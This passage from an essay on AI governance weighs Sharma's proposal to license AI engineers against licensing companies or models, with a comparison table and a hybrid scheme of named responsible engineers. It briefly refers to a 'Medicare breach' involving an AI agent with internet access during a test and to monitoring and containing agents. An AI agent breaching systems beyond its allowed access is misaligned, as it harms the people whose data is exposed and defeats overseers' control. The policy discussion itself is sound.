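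Many critics will say that engineers are the wrong target because executives decide what to build and when to release it. If the chief executive sets a launch date that leaves one week for testing, the engineer's skill hardly matters. Sharma answers that nobody could release the product without a licensed engineer's approval, so the executive would have to find one willing to risk her career. This answer works when a release clearly breaks a standard, but when the standard is vague, the executive can probably find an engineer who honestly thinks one week is enough. NSPE's wording would help by making executives who oversee AI systems meet the standards too, but a company would be likely to dispute who oversees which system.

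### Licensing the person, the company or the model

Governments can license companies and products as well as people. A nuclear operator needs a licence for its plant, and a drug company needs approval for each new drug. Sharma notes that AI companies have supported an agency to license AI systems. She suspects they support the idea partly because smaller rivals would struggle with the cost.

| What the government licenses | What it can take away | Covers internal tests? | Main weakness |
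|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | One person's right to do the work | Only if they count as engineering practice | She may not control the decision |
| The company | The right to develop or run powerful AI | Yes, if the licence says so | Closing a large company may be unthinkable |
| The model | The right to release one product | Not if approval comes only before release | Nobody agrees how safe a model must be |

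A law that required approval only before release wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach. A personal licence might have made an engineer think harder about the agent's internet access, if the test wasn't exempt as research. A company licence could have required OpenAI to monitor all its agents and prove to a regulator that the monitoring worked. The company licence is the most useful of the three for dangers that arise inside a company.

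Company licences are harder to revoke than personal ones. A regulator will hesitate to shut down a developer if millions of people and businesses depend on its models, and the developer will know it. Taking away one person's licence does little harm to anyone else, so a regulator can realistically do it. Model licences fall in between, since the regulator can hold back a new model while customers keep using the previous one.

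A government could license both companies and individuals. A frontier developer's licence could name the people with responsible charge of each major release and each high-risk test, just as a hospital's licence names its radiation safety officer. The company would have to tell the regulator before replacing any of them. Only those people, perhaps a few dozen at each company, would need a personal licence. Their exam could concentrate on subjects that experts agree about, such as containing agents, designing tests and reporting what a test could have missed.

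This would keep the best part of Sharma's plan, the requirement that a licensed engineer give approval, without making thousands of engineers pass an exam. It would give junior researchers less protection. They could take a worrying result to the named engineer, who would have to consider it before signing, but they would have no licence of their own to cite if a manager told them to drop it.
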